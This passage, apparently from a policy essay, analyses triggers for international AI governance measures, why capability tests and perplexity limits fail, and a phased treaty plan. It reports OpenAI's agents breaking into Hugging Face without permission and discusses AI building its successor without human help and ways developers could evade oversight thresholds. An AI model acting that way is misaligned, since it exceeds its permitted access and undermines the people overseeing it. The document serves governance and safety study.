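Accidents make good triggers for emergency measures, because a break-in at another company is harder to explain away than a test score. Relying on them alone is dangerous, since the first serious accident might be irreversible. In all four cases the company decided when it was safe to continue, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a company would obey a trigger set by someone else.

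### Rules for every developer

By the end of November, people at both companies were calling for limits on the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI laws. La Nación reports that one of these is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to stop a new model from immediately creating its successor without human involvement. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version. Government agencies or authorised outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones, and evaluators inside each company would have access similar to an employee's.

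OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI. These limits could be based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, a model that began solving open mathematics problems scored about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. However, the company's proposal for shared rules does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from the news site ai-today.org.

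Critics disagree about who should apply such rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on the officials who could shut AI down, and that big companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker.

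### How triggers fail

An AI can get full marks on a test before it reaches the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI then built a version from 20 recently disclosed ones. Anthropic has a similar problem with biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A treaty should therefore define the danger in words and let the certifier replace the tests.

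The result can also depend on how people score it. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's own code, so a score of 0.76 from another company could mean something different. A developer could also stay within a perplexity limit while its AI became more dangerous, because letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without changing its perplexity.

Baselines cause similar confusion. The threshold for outside review in version 3.0 compares a model's effect with progress in 2018–2024. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year sounds similar, but it uses a different baseline, and METR did not attribute the whole speed-up to AI. METR's range is also so wide that people could dispute whether the threshold had been met under either definition.

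Developers control most of the evidence. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer approve the risk reports. The company also decides whether a model is capable enough, and its report redacted enough, to require outside review. Williams and Freund write that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Evaluators with the same access as employees would help, but few governments could supply them soon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

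Even honest experts may disagree about a reading, and waiting for better evidence may not help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The outcome then depends on how the trigger is worded. A trigger that requires proof of danger lets the developer proceed while there is doubt, whereas OpenAI's standard in August, that it could not rule out the danger, favours caution. Under the earlier formula for choosing a deadline, a government that thinks acting a year late is nine times as bad as acting a year early should act at a 10 per cent probability, far short of proof. The cautious wording leads to more false alarms, so it is best for measures that are easy to undo.

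### Four years of work and two years of warning

The last problem is that a trigger may leave too little time to act, even if everyone agrees on the reading. Suppose a treaty takes four years to negotiate, ratify and put into practice, and the trigger goes off two years before AI becomes dangerous. If governments start work when it goes off, they finish two years late. To be ready in time, they must complete at least two years of the work before the trigger. Since they don't know when it will go off, they have to start now.

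Planners could set the trigger lower to get more warning, but AI improves so fast that they would have to set it extremely low. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can finish tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours.

| Warning needed | Threshold if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Threshold if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 hours | 190 hours |
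| 4 years | 12 minutes | 17 hours |

At the faster rate, a trigger meant to give four years' warning would have had to be set at 12-minute tasks, which AI could complete well before 2026. Even at the slower rate, the trigger would have gone off by now, since recent models can finish tasks that take a person a working week. Hardly any government in 2024 would have started negotiating a treaty because an AI could complete a 12-minute programming task.

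Some measures need only a short warning. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Governments could agree on similar measures, such as a rehearsed procedure for pausing the largest training runs, and start them when a trigger condition is met. Preparation for slower measures should start immediately, and the trigger should determine only when the finished system comes into use.

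### The first phase, rewritten

The table applies this to the example plan. Each measure starts when its trigger occurs or on its backstop date, whichever comes first. The panel is a group of experts whom the member states appoint and developers must let in.

| | Reporting treaty | Verification system | Binding authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original date | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |
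| Trigger | An AI system breaks into an outside organisation's computers without permission | AI progress at any developer is probably three times as fast as in autumn 2025 | Experts cannot rule out that an AI could build its successor without human help |
| Who certifies | Any member's AI agency | Majority of the panel | Majority of the panel |
| Required action and time allowed | Open a reporting channel within 30 days; the treaty follows | Start inspections within 90 days, with whatever equipment exists | Pause the largest training runs at once; open the authority within a month |
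| Backstop date | End of 2027 | End of 2031 | End of 2032 |
| Preparation from now | Name officials, set up secure lines, agree a common form | Declare large data centres, train inspectors, build and test equipment | Draft the founding text, rehearse a pause |
| Review | Yearly | Every six months | Every six months |
| Way out if progress is slow | Keep the channel with fewer staff | Fewer visits after two years without significant progress | Postpone the backstop by up to two years at a time; after opening, powers lapse unless members renew them |

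The first trigger occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Governments should therefore open a simple reporting channel now and write the treaty afterwards. The second trigger is close, since the top of METR's range for Anthropic was already a tripling.

Verification keeps its original date as a backstop because it needs about five years of work. The authority's backstop moves forward three years, to the date from the earlier illustrative model for a government that thinks being late is twice as bad as being early. The probabilities in that model are invented, and anyone who rejects them would need a different date.

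A backstop date protects the plan from most of the failures above. If the panel deadlocks, a test reaches its ceiling or a company hides its results, the measure still starts on that date.

The order should be reversed for lifting a restriction. A training pause should last until both a minimum period has passed and the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's delay to January works this way.

### The new phase in a fast world

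Suppose AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. The reporting channel opens early that year, so governments hear about accidents almost two years sooner than under the original plan. In spring the panel finds that progress has tripled, and by summer inspectors are visiting the data centres that states have declared. In autumn the panel can't rule out that an AI could build its successor, so training stops and delegates meet with a draft already written.

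The original plan would have produced nothing by then, but this version still fails in important ways. The verification equipment is less than one year into a five-year programme, so inspectors can't detect a hidden project or confirm that everyone has paused. A binding treaty that takes four years would not be ready until the end of 2030. Until then, members would be relying on a provisional authority and on promises, and the country in the lead could easily break its promises.

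The triggers may not bind anyone in that year either. The reporting treaty would have to contain the rules for the later steps. Until states ratify it, the whole scheme consists of voluntary pledges, which the United States or China could rewrite as easily as Anthropic rewrote its own.

### The new phase in a slow world

Now suppose full automation comes only in 2045. The reporting channel is still useful, since ordinary AI systems cause accidents too. Inspections begin at the end of 2031. After two years without significant progress, inspectors visit less often. The inspections waste some money but keep trained people in place.

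The authority is a harder case. At the end of 2032 members see no need for it and postpone it by two years. If they keep postponing it every two years, they will have done so seven times by the end of 2044. Officials will have stopped preparing for it because the date keeps moving, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described. If members refused to postpone, the authority would open 13 years early and might spend that time restricting useful AI.

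The trigger stays in force throughout, so a sudden acceleration in 2043 could still open the authority before its latest backstop date. But the panel would have to notice it. Developers who knew the threshold could spread their research among several companies, so that none appeared to have tripled its pace. And after 16 years of reporting that nothing urgent had happened, the experts might be slow to recognise a real acceleration.
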